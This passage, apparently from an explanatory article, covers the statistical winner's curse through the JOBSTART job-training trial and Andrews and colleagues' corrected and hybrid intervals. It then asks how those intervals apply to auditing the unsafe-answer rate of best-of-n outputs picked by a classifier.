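The main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for young Americans who had left school early. At one of its 13 sites, in San Jose, training raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government copied the programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the site with the highest estimated effect contained its true effect only about 80% of the time.

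The method uses the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. If the estimates are independent, the winner's estimate follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of that curve. The table shows this correction for a winner that scores 85 when errors have a spread of 10 points.

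| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 55 | 85.0 |
| 75 | 81.9 |
| 80 | 74.3 |
| 84 | about 17 |

A clear winner's score needs almost no correction. San Jose was a clear winner, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain why the copies failed. After a near-tie, the corrected estimate can be implausibly low and its interval extremely wide, because a score just above the cutoff gives little information about the true value.

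They therefore recommend a hybrid that also uses a simpler interval wide enough to cover all the options at once. For 16 independent candidates, the simpler interval is the score plus or minus 2.95 standard deviations of the error, or 29 points here. In their second application, which picked neighbourhoods by the later incomes of children who grew up there, the hybrid intervals averaged 3.6 percentile points wide, compared with 21.5 for the method based only on the cut-off curve. The hybrid's guarantee holds on average over whichever option wins, not for each possible winner separately.

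### Do these intervals suit best-of-n?

An operator could calculate such an interval for each prompt, with the candidates as options and the classifier's scores as estimates. But the method, like shrinkage, requires knowing the size of the errors, which the operator can't learn from a classifier's scores.

Each prompt also has its own winner, and the operator wants to know how often the winners are unsafe. Labelling the 300 winners measures that directly. Three hundred intervals, each dozens of points wide, don't give that rate, and neither does averaging the corrected estimates. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but its errors don't average out to zero, and a few near-ties would dominate the result. If answers are simply safe or unsafe, each winner's true value is 0 or 1, and an interval that contains both doesn't show which it is.

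The method does suit a choice between whole systems. Suppose an operator audits eight settings, such as different values of n, with 300 labelled winners each, and keeps the setting with the lowest unsafe rate. If the true rate is 5% for all of them and the audits are independent, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the lowest will average about 3.2%. As in JOBSTART, the operator picks one winner from a fixed list, and the errors come from sampling. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers another method for such cases, designed to give tighter intervals when one option is clearly best.

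The operator can also make each audit stricter. With eight settings, a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires 505 winners per setting, all of them safe, instead of 299 for a single setting chosen in advance. It usually takes fewer labels to choose a setting using the existing ones and then audit it again on about 300 new prompts.
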